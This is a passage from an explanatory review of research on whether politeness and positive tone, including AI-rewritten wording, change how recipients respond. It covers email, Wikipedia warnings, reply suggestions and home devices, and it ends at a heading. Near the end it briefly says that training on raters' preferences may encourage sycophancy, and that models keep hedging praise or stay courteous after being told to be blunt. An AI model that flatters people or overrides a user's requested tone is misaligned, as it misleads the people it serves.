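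The regression grouped messages by driver, which accounts for the tendency of one person's replies to resemble each other, but it still relied partly on comparisons between drivers. Comparing only messages to the same driver would have removed the effect of lasting differences in how keen drivers were, though not the effect of changes in a driver's mood or progress.

Ordinary controls can leave an estimate pointing in the wrong direction. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) used real Amazon reviews of music but simulated the clicks, so they knew the true effect. In the hardest case they tested, a positive review lowered the chance of a click by 15 percentage points. Adjusting for the type of product, but not for the rest of the text, gave an estimated increase of 6.3 points. They then used a language model to adjust for whatever else in each review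 predicted clicks. This reduced the estimated increase to 0.5 points, which is close to zero but still far from the true effect.

Pryzant and colleagues also found that estimates quickly became unreliable when the tone labels were less than 80% accurate. The Stanford classifier fell below that level whenever its makers moved it from one website to another.

### A reply generator with adjustable tone

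For their second study, Wang and colleagues built a program that answers drivers in a tone its operator chooses. It uses a design then common in machine translation, in which an encoder turns the driver's message into a list of numbers and a decoder uses them to write a reply word by word. The researchers added a component between the two that combines the encoder's numbers with a politeness score and a positive sentiment score.

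The researchers trained the program on four fifths of 233,571 pairs of driver messages and staff replies, and kept the rest for checking and testing. During training, the two scores came from the reply staff had sent, so the program learned which wording went with which scores. Afterwards, an operator could raise a score and ask for a new reply.

Wang and colleagues compared the program with a version that lacked the tone component. They used BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a text shares with a reference text, here the real staff replies. The version without the component scored 3.2 and the full program scored 9.9, which is still low. They concluded that the full program preserved the content better. But it had an unfair advantage, because the two tone scores it was given came from the reply it was trying to match. Staff often used templates, and the two tone scores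 might have greatly narrowed down which template they had used.

They then raised each setting by one standard deviation:

| | Politeness | Positivity |
|---|---|---|
| Average software score, original setting | 0.601 | 0.147 |
| Average software score, raised setting | 0.737 | 0.259 |
| Most raters preferred the raised version | 44% | 28% |
| Most raters preferred the original version | 13% | 35% |
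| Most raters found the original reply appropriate | 34% | 58% |
| Most raters found the raised reply appropriate | 35% | 62.5% |

Here "preferred" means judged more polite or more positive. People noticed the rise in politeness but not the rise in positivity. Even for politeness, neither version got a majority in 43% of cases.

In the politeness task, raters judged only about 34% of the replies a reasonable answer to the driver. Wang and colleagues noted that making the tone more polite did not change this share, and inferred that the content was appropriate and unaffected. But a share that low doesn't show that the content was appropriate. The gap between the two tasks is also odd, because the same program wrote the replies at the original setting in both. Different people rated the two tasks, so the ratings seem to have depended heavily on who gave them.

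Raising the setting could also change what a reply said. In one example shown to raters, a driver wanted an inspection site close to home. One version gave a link to a list of sites, and the other promised to send a link to the nearest one. A driver could use the first link immediately but would have to wait for the second. If the company had sent such pairs to real drivers, a difference in outcomes might have come from the link rather than the tone.

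No driver received a generated reply in the second study, so it shows that software could adjust politeness but not whether doing so helped anyone finish signing up. The first study doesn't show this either, because people wrote the messages it covers. Wang and colleagues acknowledged both limitations and called for A/B tests, in which a company sends different versions of a message to randomly chosen groups of people.

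### When everyone asks for the same thing

Comparing messages that all make the same request reduces confounding by message type. For *How to Ask for a Favor*, Althoff, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2014) collected 5,728 requests from Random Acts of Pizza, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to buy them a pizza. The giver gets nothing in return, and one person can meet the whole request. Of the requests collected, 24.6% succeeded.

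They tested 19 politeness markers from the Stanford work, adjusting for the asker's standing on Reddit, the request's length and timing, and the story in it. Only gratitude predicted success. Its coefficient implies that expressing thanks would raise a typical request's chance of success from 24.6% to about 30%. Testing 19 markers makes a chance finding more likely, but the estimate was more than three times its standard error, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

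Strongly positive wording had no statistically significant link with success. The estimate was equivalent to a rise of nearly 3 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from just below zero to about 6 points, so the data fit either no effect or a modest benefit.

Content was more strongly linked to success than tone was. Adding a picture, usually as evidence (an empty fridge, for example), was associated with a rise in the success rate from 24.6% to about 42%. Requests that mentioned a lost job or unpaid rent did better than those that mentioned a party. Likewise, a bank that wants Sam's proof of address might gain more by explaining why it needs the document than by adding "please".

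Althoff and colleagues suggest that politeness mattered little because there was little risk of offence or embarrassment. People come to the forum to ask for pizza, so asking offends nobody, and a reader can refuse by scrolling past. A routine reminder is similar, since Sam expects the bank to ask for documents and can ignore the message without embarrassment. If the suggestion is right, politeness should matter more for requests that are unexpected, personal or hard to refuse.

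### Replies are not always a success

In an earlier study from 2008, Burke and Kraut, in *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, looked at 576 posts that opened discussions in 12 online groups. Kraut later co-authored the driver study. Instead of using a classifier, they recruited 194 readers, who gave each post an average of 14 ratings. The table gives the number of replies they estimated for a post of average length that was ruder or more polite than the overall average, in seven of the groups:

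| Group | Replies to a rude post | Replies to a polite post |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Life extension | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| C programming | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| Diabetes | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| Electronics design | 1.80 | 1.31 |
| Economics | 1.32 | 0.54 |
| Atheism | 2.90 | 0.75 |

Polite posts got more replies than rude ones in six of the 12 groups and fewer in the other six, though in some groups the difference was negligible. In the atheism group, rude posts often started long arguments or came from people trying to provoke one. In the mathematics group, people mostly wanted help with formulas or software. The reply counts include angry rebuttals as well as useful answers. The figures for any single group are also unreliable because the groups averaged only 48 posts each.

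Positive wording doesn't seem to help on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, either. *How to Ask for Technical Help* (2017) reports that questions in a neutral style were more likely to succeed, and that expressing positive or negative emotion may reduce the chance of an answer. It recommends adding code and being concise.

Politeness may also work differently at different points in a conversation. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Modeling the Linguistic and Social Factors that Predict Email Response*, analysed about 11 million emails that people sent to public mailing lists in 2009, most of them about technical matters. They recognised that an email saying only "Thank you!" is polite but rarely gets a reply, so messages of this type could make politeness seem to reduce replies.

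They therefore labelled 1,811 emails by purpose and by whether the sender expected an answer, and trained a model to label the rest. They then paired each answered email with an unanswered one that seemed equally likely to get an answer, based on its purpose, length, timing and place in the discussion. They had over 800,000 pairs of opening emails and as many pairs of later ones. Polite opening emails were more likely to get a reply, but polite emails later in a discussion were less likely to get one.

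Xu and colleagues suggest that following social conventions makes a first email acceptable to a wide audience but hinders smooth communication later. Another possible explanation is that the analysis failed to exclude some closing remarks. Their model was poor at recognising emails that contained only pleasantries, and an email such as "Thanks, that fixed it" both shares information and ends a conversation. If the reversal is real, the driver study's single coefficient for politeness may combine two opposite links, one early in an exchange and one later, since its exchanges could last for weeks.

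### Adjustment can also make the link larger

Better controls need not shrink the result. Pryzant and colleagues applied their method to complaints that customers had sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that forwards them to the companies concerned. They asked whether polite complaints were more likely to get a response within 15 days. The estimate depended heavily on what they adjusted for:

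| Adjustment | Estimated gain in timely responses, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| Product and company | 4.0 |
| Product and company, plus the rest of the text | 6.3 |
| Product and company, with improved politeness labels | 9.6 |
| All of these | 10.3 |

All five estimates are positive, but the largest is more than three times the smallest. One possible reason is that people with serious problems write angrier complaints and companies deal with those problems faster, which would hide part of the benefit of politeness. The benefit could also be partly hidden in the driver data if staff became more polite when a driver stopped answering. The adjusted figures still depend on the text containing everything that affects both tone and speed, but a company may know things about a customer that the complaint doesn't mention.

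Pryzant and colleagues proved that when an analysis fully adjusts for the text, inaccurate tone labels can shrink the estimated effect of tone but can't enlarge or reverse it. The proof assumes that the labels are better than chance and that politeness either always helps or always hurts. Burke and Kraut's results suggest that the second assumption often fails when a study mixes different audiences.

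### Notices from bots

People wrote nearly all the messages in these studies, but *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about automated ones. The researchers collected 11.8 million notices telling Reddit users that a moderator had removed their post. Accounts they identified as bots sent 86% of the notices. They then looked at whether users kept breaking rules, posted much less, or carried on within the rules.

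Notices with warm or positive wording were associated with less repeated rule-breaking, and longer notices with more. But notices that addressed the user directly in positive terms were associated with more rule-breaking, though also with fewer users withdrawing. Measuring only whether users kept posting would miss the increase in rule-breaking.

Zhou and colleagues say their data cannot establish cause and effect. They also found that the typical user had almost no chance of further removals, whichever kind of account sent the notice. They describe some statistically significant differences between the kinds of sender as negligible.

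Message type complicates this comparison too. Over half of the bots' notices concerned problems with the user's account, compared with about one in six from moderators' personal accounts. Zhou and colleagues write that warmth was no longer significant once they accounted for the kind of violation, but they actually tested whether the link with warmth differed between kinds of violation. Finding no such difference doesn't show that there is no link. Communities whose moderators write warm notices may also attract more agreeable members, who might have followed the rules after a blunt notice too.

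## Does changing the tone on purpose change what recipients do?

Researchers have to vary the wording themselves and randomly assign who gets which version to separate the effect of tone from the effects of message type, sender and recipient. Ben-Zion and Lazebnik (2026) did this with ordinary work emails in *Playful AI in Professional Email*. Software rewrites changed how positive the emails were but made no detectable difference to how many people opened or answered them. In a trial of Wikipedia's warnings to newcomers, one friendly version prompted more of them to write back, while another friendly version seems to have discouraged some from editing.

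### 16,880 work emails

In the experiment, 121 employees of six companies sent 16,880 emails over three weeks. They wrote some without help, and GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, rewrote their drafts of the others in either a playful or a professional tone. A person still sent each email, so the rewrites were AI-assisted messages.

Harel's (2026) interview with Lazebnik in an Israeli magazine, *מייל של בוט, שנפתח על ידי בוט, שנענה על ידי בוט*, gives more detail about the study. The companies worked in software, hardware, services and medical devices, in Israel, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine. The researchers told GPT-5 to change only style and tone, and to keep the facts, names, dates and requested actions. Professional rewrites had to be formal and concise. Playful ones had to be light-hearted but suitable for a workplace, in styles including pirate and mock-medieval. A pirate email might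 open with "Ahoy" instead of "Hi", and a medieval one might promise something when the sun rises instead of tomorrow morning.

Each employee went through all three conditions in a random order. This crossover design compares each employee with themselves, so if one person's emails always get quick answers, that helps all three conditions, not just one.

The rewrites changed more than how cheerful the emails were. "When the sun rises" is vaguer than "tomorrow morning", so the rewrites did not always keep the exact meaning. Recipients might also answer a pirate email because it is funny, or ignore it because it looks like a prank. Some recipients probably got emails in more than one condition, and an email that opened with "Ahoy" could affect how they read one that opened with "Hi" a week later.

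Playful rewriting raised the average positivity score by 0.068, and professional rewriting lowered it by 0.041. Chance alone would very rarely produce changes this large. But neither had a statistically significant effect on open rates, reply rates, or reply times.

### An indirect effect without a total effect

Ben-Zion and Lazebnik then compared emails from the same sender and found that recipients opened and answered the more positive ones more often. Each extra point of positivity multiplied the odds of opening by 2.05 and the odds of a reply by 3.32. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a reply rate of 25% means odds of one to three.

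These ratios sound large because a point of positivity is a large change. Harel reports that the open rate rose from about 50% for the most negative emails to about 67% for the most positive, and the reply rate rose from 14% to about 33%. An open rate of 50% means odds of 1, and multiplying those odds by 2.05 gives an open rate of 67%, so one point covers roughly the whole range from the most negative emails to the most positive. Playful rewriting moved the average email about a fifteenth of that range.

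The researchers linked the finding that playful rewriting makes emails more positive to the finding that more positive emails get more replies. They call this an indirect effect of rewriting on replies, and conclude that AI assistance shapes engagement through the tone of the language it produces.

The random order of conditions supports the claim that rewriting raised positivity, but not that positivity raised replies, because the study did not randomize which of a sender's emails were positive. An employee may write cheerfully to a close colleague who always answers, and stiffly to a supplier who is late with a delivery. Comparing emails from the same sender removes lasting differences between senders, but not these differences between recipients. The same problem made the driver study hard to interpret.

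The results on email opening suggest that something like this happened. Positive emails had much higher odds of being opened, yet the tone of the body can hardly affect opening unless it shows in the subject line or a preview. A friendly relationship between sender and recipient would explain both the cheerful wording and the opening.

Lazebnik has another explanation. The link between positivity and opening was stronger for emails sent outside the company, and Lazebnik told Harel that colleagues already know each other from corridors and meetings, while clients and suppliers may know the sender mainly through email. Warmth would then matter more to outsiders. That is plausible for replies, but outsiders can't tell how warm an email is before opening it, though they might expect warmth if the sender's earlier emails had been warm.

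In this kind of analysis, the total effect of a rewrite is its indirect effect, which works through positivity, plus its direct effect, which works in any other way. If playful rewriting gained replies through positivity but did not change replies overall, something else about it must have lost the same number, perhaps because the pirate talk confused some recipients. If nothing else about it lost replies, either positivity did not cause the extra replies, or the total effect was real but too small to detect.

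The size of the gain that the path predicts can be worked out from the published figures. The table assumes that recipients normally open 60% of emails and answer 25%, which are both within the ranges that Harel reports:

| | Playful rewriting | Professional rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Change in positivity | +0.068 | −0.041 |
| Odds of opening, multiplied by | 1.050 | 0.971 |
| Predicted open rate | 61.2% | 59.3% |
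| Odds of a reply, multiplied by | 1.085 | 0.952 |
| Predicted reply rate | 26.6% | 24.1% |

For example, 3.32 to the power of 0.068 is 1.085, and raising odds of one to three by 8.5% increases the reply rate from 25% to 26.6%. So even if the whole path is causal, playful rewriting would produce about 16 extra replies per 1,000 emails.

The experiment was too small to detect a gain like that reliably. If the emails were split evenly, each condition had about 5,600, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 1.6 percentage points between two conditions. This figure is rough because it treats every email as independent. The experiment would have needed about 12,000 emails per condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the predicted gain. At its actual size, it would very probably have detected a gain of five points.

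The randomised comparison is good evidence against a large effect on replies, but only weak evidence against a small one. The indirect path is a reasonable hypothesis to test in a bigger trial, though it is weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions. Harel writes that reply rates plunge when people ask AI to sound professional, but the experiment found no significant drop, and even the indirect path implies a fall of less than one point.

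### What people say they would answer

Asking people whether they would reply can give much more favourable results. In *CrowdTone* (2017), paid online workers improved the tone of emails, and the original recipients then judged the new versions. The recipients had answered 59% of the original emails and said they would answer 92% of the improved ones. That increase of 33 percentage points is about twenty times the gain predicted from the indirect path.

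This compares what people did with what they said they would do. Someone reading an email for a study is already paying attention to it, while someone checking a real inbox has other emails to read. Saying "I would reply" is also easier than replying. The email experiment tested a different kind of rewriting, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but a company that relied on stated intentions would probably expect far too much from a change of tone.

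Marketing emails are closer to Sam's reminder, since a company sends them in bulk to customers who may ignore them. In Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?*, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu compared emails written by human copywriters and by language models at an online wine retailer. In one experiment, both performed about equally well, though the AI emails cost far less to produce. This is weak evidence about the effect of tone, because that model had learned from the retailer's most successful emails. Customers didn't seem to notice anything unusual, which Chicago Booth takes as a sign that the AI had picked up the company's voice.

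### Friendlier warnings on Wikipedia

Someone who receives a workplace email usually has a reason to answer it, but a newcomer to Wikipedia whose edit has just been rejected can leave. Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues estimated in *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?* (2012) that bots and semi-automated tools sent at least 80% of the first messages new users received, many of them warnings. One of these tools, Huggle, lets a volunteer undo an edit and post a ready-made warning in moments.

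The standard warning told newcomers that someone had undone their edit because it appeared "to be unconstructive". It also told them to practise on a test page called the sandbox, describe each edit in a summary, and read an introduction to editing. For about two weeks in autumn 2011, the researchers compared it with two friendlier versions. In both, the volunteer gave a username, took responsibility for undoing the edit and invited questions. One version kept the instructions, while the other dropped them and added "Wikipedia is written by people like you and me."

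Of the 4,512 people who received a warning, 2,451 looked at it within a month, and the analysis covers only them. Leaving out the rest should barely bias the results, because Wikipedia announces every message with the same banner, so the wording could hardly affect who looked.

The table shows how each friendly version compared with the standard warning, mostly over the next 72 hours. The figures apply to a registered user who had received a message before but had made no recent edits:

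| Outcome | Friendly, with instructions | Friendly, without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to articles | −1.05 | +0.45 (not significant) |
| Edits to users' talk pages | −0.19 (not significant) | +0.31 |
| Contact with the volunteer who sent the warning | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.28 |
| Odds of continuing to edit | × 0.44 | × 1.09 (not significant) |
| Odds of another warning | × 0.83 (not significant) | × 1.21 (not significant) |

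The friendly version without instructions clearly increased contact with the volunteer, but only among registered users. Among unregistered users, who made up most of the sample, the increase was about 0.01. The friendly version with instructions reduced editing among unregistered users, except those who were already active editors. Based on the model, this reduction would disappear once a user had made three or four article edits in the previous three days.

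Among registered newcomers who had never received a message before, the friendly version without instructions raised the odds of continuing to edit to about 1.9 times those under the standard warning.

Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The published tables contain 72 estimates of how a friendly version, alone or in combination with a user characteristic, changed an outcome. Fifteen were statistically significant at the usual threshold, compared with the three or four expected by chance. The increase in contact is among the most secure results, because chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times. The two results for continuing to edit are much less secure.

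Geiger and colleagues describe the friendly messages as "much more successful across a variety of outcome metrics". Their figures support this for some recipients of the version without instructions, but not for the version with instructions. Tone alone doesn't explain the increase in contact, because both friendly versions also invited questions and linked to the volunteer's talk page. An invitation to write back adds information, as "You're all set" does in the bank's cheerful reminder to Sam.

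Some Wikipedians had worried that a friendlier warning would be a weaker deterrent. Neither version detectably changed whether newcomers received another warning, though the margin of error does not rule out a moderate increase.

Accounts differ on whether this was a randomised trial. Geiger and colleagues write that the software inserted one of the three warnings at random, and they interpret the differences as causal. According to *Template A/B testing*, Wikimedia's page about the tests, the software chose a warning based on the time, and the tests were "live observational studies, not randomized controlled experiments". This method would be as good as random if the choice changed every second or so, but if it changed every few hours, different versions would have reached different groups, such as schoolchildren and office workers, who edit at different times of day.

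### Shorter warnings did about as well

A follow-up in late 2011 tested brevity as well as friendliness. Faulkner, Walling and Pinchuk (2012), in *Etiquette in Wikipedia*, studied registered editors who had made at least five edits before getting a first warning through Huggle. They measured how far each editor's activity fell in the three days after the warning, compared with all their earlier activity.

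| New warning | Editors with new warning | Editors with standard warning | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 26 | 44 | 0.03 |
| Friendlier | 29 | 35 | 0.135 |
| Shorter and friendlier | 32 | 32 | 0.01 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the wording had no effect. Editing fell less with the new warning in all three tests. Faulkner and colleagues concluded that easy changes to a first warning could substantially increase participation.

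That is too confident for groups this small. The researchers also chose the three-day period after seeing which period tended to show the largest effect, which makes the p-values smaller than they should be. They left out editors whom Wikipedia later blocked, so the results would not show whether friendly warnings encourage vandals. The printed coefficient and standard error for the friendlier warning also imply a p-value of about 0.007, not the reported 0.135.

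If the results hold, friendliness may not be the main reason. The shorter warning was simpler, and the friendlier one also dropped the instructions that linked to policy pages. Both gave newcomers less to read and do, whereas adding polite phrases usually makes a message longer.

Wikipedia's WikiProject User warnings lists eleven tests of message wording on the English site between July 2011 and March 2012, and these two papers cover only some of them. If researchers were more likely to write up the successful tests, the published results would be too favourable.

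Other attempts to keep newcomers have had mixed results. The Signpost's *Technology report* (2012) describes a trial in which new editors who saw a message after every edit they saved made more edits, with no change in quality, so getting any response may matter more than its tone. A later experiment with newcomers on French Wikipedia did not increase retention, and its researchers suggested that an earlier success at the Teahouse, a help forum for new editors, might have been a false positive (The Signpost, 2021). In Community Data Science's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia*, a researcher who tested a game-like tutorial reports that users loved it, but that it did not affect how much they went on to contribute.

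### A polite device in the home

Software that speaks to the same person every day has more chances to influence or annoy them. In *Polite or Direct?*, Hu, Qu and colleagues (2022) put smart displays (speakers with a touchscreen) in the homes of 15 people aged 61 to 86. Each person used a polite version and a direct version for five days each, in random order. Every day they had four tasks to do in a health application, such as watching a lesson on chronic pain or rating their own health.

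The direct version gave orders such as "Tell me your rating from one to five." The polite version used softer wording such as "could you", and suggestions such as "Let's begin the lesson now?" The results were:

| | Polite | Direct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of daily tasks completed | 74% | 74% | 0.77 |
| Minutes of use per day | 24.4 | 19.4 | 0.18 |
| Minutes on the lesson per day | 10.6 | 6.7 | 0.11 |
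| Rating for "The system sounds polite" | 6.87 | 6.67 | 0.04 |

Participants completed the same share of tasks with both versions. They spent about five minutes a day longer with the polite one, though this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a company that measured engagement by time spent would rate the polite version as more engaging, even though participants took longer to complete the same share of tasks.

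Participants barely noticed the difference in politeness. They rated both versions close to the top of the scale, and only one person mentioned that the wording differed. Many judged politeness by the soft voice and unhurried pace, which were the same in both versions. A larger contrast might have had a larger effect.

The setting also limited how much tone could change what participants did. They had agreed to help with a study, and the researchers had given them a daily to-do list. One explained, "I'm just doing some tasks... 'cause I was doing it for you." Someone who finishes a task as a favour to the researchers will probably finish it whatever tone the device uses. Another participant said that after the second or third time "it's just a voice", which fits the idea that politeness loses its effect with repetition.

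Hu and colleagues expected people to be more forgiving of errors by the polite version, but they report the opposite, with a p-value of 0.04. However, they used a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A test that allows for either direction gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the result may well be due to chance.

### Robots that need help

A robot stuck on a pavement has to ask a stranger for physical help. Brown and Levinson's sum suggests that politeness should matter more here than in a routine email, because the social distance and the imposition are both larger. In *Help Me Please*, Srinivasan and Takayama (2016) studied which politeness strategies robots could use to get help from people.

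Who makes a request may matter at least as much as how it is worded. *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* describes an experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues in which participants responded well when a person made the request through a remote link, but ignored the command when it came from the robot. If people don't feel that a robot is entitled to ask, softer wording may not be enough. However, Hu and colleagues cite healthcare research in which robots with polite speech and gestures were more likely to improve patients' compliance.

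Designers have also tried approaches other than politeness. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) compares a spoken request that treats helping as work, an emotional one that treats it as care, and a playful one that treats it as a game. The 24 participants met the robots in virtual reality, and the study assessed qualities such as how clear, polite and appropriate each request was. Those judgements are useful to designers, but they may not predict who would stop on a real street, where people may be in a hurry.

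### Where tone helped, and where it didn't

| Trial | Sender and recipient | What recipients could do | Effect of friendlier wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Zion and Lazebnik | Employees writing to colleagues, clients and suppliers | Open and answer an email | None detected |
| Geiger and colleagues | A volunteer and a newcomer whose edit they rejected | Ask a question, keep editing | More contact without instructions; less editing by some users with them |
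| Faulkner and colleagues | The same | Keep editing | Possibly a smaller drop in activity |
| Hu and colleagues | A device and its owner | Finish four small daily tasks | None on tasks; perhaps more minutes of use |

The warnings had the clearest effects. They are the most face-threatening messages in the table because they tell a stranger that their work was not good enough. Work emails and daily health tasks are mostly routine, and people have reasons to deal with them that don't depend on tone. This fits the suggestion by Althoff and colleagues that politeness matters less where a request embarrasses nobody. A bank's reminder to Sam is closer to the routine cases, so judging by these trials, a friendlier version would probably make little difference to whether Sam uploads the document.

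Reactance explains one result better than liking does. If newcomers mainly wanted to be liked, both friendly warnings should have helped. Instead, the friendly warning that told them what to do reduced editing among less active users, and the one that left them free to choose did not. But the warning without instructions was also shorter and added a line about "people like you and me". Geiger and colleagues did not test the standard warning with its instructions removed, so newcomers may have been responding to the lack of instructions, the extra friendliness, or both.

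## Do writing assistants make messages more upbeat, and how do recipients react?

Researchers chose which tone to test in the trials above, but a writing assistant can change a message's tone even if its user only wanted to save time. Current assistants make people's writing sound friendlier and more optimistic. Readers tend to respond well when they don't know that AI helped, but they often think less of the sender if they know or suspect it.

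### Short, cheerful replies in Outlook

Reply suggestions are a simple kind of writing assistant in which the email program shows a few ready-made answers, such as "No worries!", and the user clicks one to start a reply. In *I Can't Reply with That*, Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) examined 8.3 million suggestions that Microsoft's Outlook showed to North American users in May and June 2019. The system chose them three at a time from a set based on the 20,000 most common replies at a large email provider.

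The suggestions Outlook showed were shorter and more positive than the full set it could choose from. The ones users clicked were shorter and more positive still, though by a smaller margin, so both the software and its users contributed to the cheerful tone. Users also seemed to prefer polite suggestions, even when Outlook ranked them lower.

The link between positivity and clicks was weak. A suggestion's positive score on VADER had a correlation of 0.084 with how often people clicked it, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in clicks. There was no significant link when positivity was measured with a second word-counting tool. The researchers didn't look at the emails, so they couldn't tell whether people chose "Great!" because it was cheerful or because the email contained good news.

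Robertson and colleagues also interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company, whose comments show that a cheerful suggestion can still be rude. One worried that the system would suggest "that's great news" in reply to an email about a death. Another estimated that about half the suggestions seemed impolite because they were so curt. Curtness matters most in a refusal, because people expect a reason and three words are too few to give one.

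### Suggested replies as an experiment

The Outlook logs record which replies people chose, but not how they affected the recipients. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised experiments on those effects. In the first, 219 pairs of online workers discussed by text message how Amazon Mechanical Turk should handle unfairly rejected work. The researchers decided at random, separately for each person, whether the chat program would offer reply suggestions from Google's system.

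People who had suggestions could ignore them, so comparing heavy users with light users would mix up the effect of the suggestions with differences between people. For example, someone bored with the task might click more suggestions and also be a worse partner.

The researchers avoided this problem by using the random offer of suggestions as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much people use suggestions and affects the outcome only through that use. Suppose Ana is chatting with Ben, and offering Ben suggestions raises the share of suggested replies among his messages from 0% to 20% and raises Ana's average rating of him by 2 points. If the offer affects Ana only through the suggestions Ben sends, going from no suggested replies to all suggested replies would raise her rating by an estimated 2 ÷ 0.20 = 10 points.

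That assumption is reasonable here because Ana didn't know whether Ben had suggestions or which of his messages came from them. It would be wrong if just seeing cheerful suggestions changed how Ben typed his other messages, but the researchers found no significant sign of this.

When suggestions were available, people used them for about one message in seven. The main results were:

| Outcome | Effect | p-value |
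|---|---|---|
| Messages sent per minute by people with suggestions | 10.2% more | 0.03 |
| How close people felt to a partner who used suggestions | Closer | 0.007 |
| How cooperative the partner seemed | More cooperative | 0.02 |
| How dominant the partner seemed | No detectable change | 0.90 |
| Positive sentiment in people's replies to that partner | More positive | 0.045 |

When people had suggestions, their own messages became slightly more positive. Sentiment rose by 0.026, apparently on VADER's scale from −1 to +1, which is about half the increase from adding an exclamation mark to "Your photo is good."

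It is also unclear how much the tone contributed to the feeling of closeness. People given suggestions answered faster and a little more cheerfully, and a quick reply can make someone seem attentive. The instrumental-variable method estimates the overall effect of using suggestions, so it can't separate the effect of tone from that of speed.

In the second experiment, each of 291 pairs received Google's suggestions, only positive suggestions, only negative suggestions, or none. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive suggestions or Google's did. But Google's suggestions did not make conversations significantly more positive than having none (p = 0.58).

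The preprint of the same title, by Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues (2021), reported that positive suggestions and Google's suggestions both made conversations more positive than having none. The journal version describes the test cited for this result as comparing only positive and negative suggestions, so it gives much weaker support to the idea that ordinary suggestions make conversations more positive.

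When the researchers excluded the suggested replies themselves from the analysis, the four groups of conversations hardly differed in tone. This fits poorly with the first experiment, where people seemed to write more positively in answer to suggested replies. That earlier result could easily be due to chance, since its p-value was close to the usual 0.05 threshold.

After the first experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues explained to participants what reply suggestions were and asked how often they thought their partner had used them. The more often participants thought their partner had used suggestions, the less cooperative they rated the partner and the less close they felt to them. But these guesses had a correlation of only 0.22 with actual use, and actual use improved the ratings.

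The researchers acknowledge that this part of their evidence is only a correlation. People may penalise partners they suspect of using AI, or the dislike may have come first, because a partner who gives short, vague answers seems both unhelpful and automated.

### What current models do to tone

A language model that writes a whole message can change its tone far more than a three-word suggestion can. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. A version of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT available in mid-2025 then wrote another paragraph based on the writer's own material, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated both paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

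These are some of the differences in how readers saw the writer or the text, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Impression | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Excited | +4.2 |
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Informative | +23.4 |

The writers had not asked to sound more cheerful, and they generally disliked the idea of AI changing the emotions they seemed to express. But they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and usually only slightly. They preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. In a follow-up, warnings that AI can distort how a writer comes across did not detectably change how often people edited. A bank that relies on its staff to correct the tone of AI drafts should therefore expect few corrections.

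AI changed readers' impressions more when the writer supplied less text. Readers rated 20 impressions from 0 to 100, and AI shifted these ratings by an average of 10.2 points when it worked from bullet points and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph.

Röttger and colleagues think training is probably the cause, because developers optimise models to produce what human raters favour, and raters may favour confident, upbeat text. Optimising for raters' preferences may also encourage sycophancy.

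In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a game to study work emails. Players act as a human resources officer and write emails about awkward situations, such as refusing a new employee a private office without spoiling the employee's enthusiasm. They compared over 600 emails by people and models. The models' emails were nearly all formal and empathetic, while people's varied much more and included some curt ones. Models also made people's emails more formal and empathetic when rewriting them.

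GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged whether each email achieved its goal. Emails written by people passed 23.5% of the time, and emails written by five models passed between 22% and 54%, depending on the model. Combining human and model writing often worked better. On the private-office task, emails written by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Haiku alone passed 40% of the time, but when either model rewrote a person's email, the result nearly always passed.

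GPT-4o also played the recipients, so no employee read these emails. Some of the curt human emails came from players who were annoyed at failing repeatedly and might write more kindly to a real colleague. The pass rates are therefore better evidence of what an AI system that screens email would reward than of how people would respond.

Models can also stay polite when instructed not to be. Nguyen and colleagues told Qwen 3 30B to rewrite emails with the lowest possible empathy and formality, and it failed until they gave it examples written by people. A customer who wants help writing a blunt email after several unanswered complaints may therefore get a courteous draft.

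A message can be polite but tactless. In this study, tact meant getting the message across without saying things that could cause trouble later. When ten models ranked the emails, the weaker ones ranked a refusal that reminded the new employee of their higher pay high. The stronger ones ranked it low, and the researchers considered it tactless and passive-aggressive. Such a reminder could still be worded politely, so an assistant that only adds courteous phrases would leave it in.

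The models are also polite in different ways from people. Zhao and Hawkins gave people and three models scenarios in which someone asks for an opinion of their work, such as a presentation, and specified the speaker's true opinion on a scale from zero to three hearts. When the opinion was favourable, people mostly dropped hedges and other negative politeness and gave plain praise. The models also gave praise, but kept hedging it. Someone who hears "I thought it was perhaps rather good" may conclude that their work wasn't good.

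Even so, human evaluators preferred the models' replies in 66% of trials. The evaluators compared two replies as onlookers, rather than receiving feedback on a presentation they had just given, and Zhao and Hawkins suspect they simply chose whichever reply sounded nicer. The chosen and rejected replies used nearly the same mix of politeness strategies, so the hedging probably had little effect on the evaluators' choices.

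### How readers respond when they don't know

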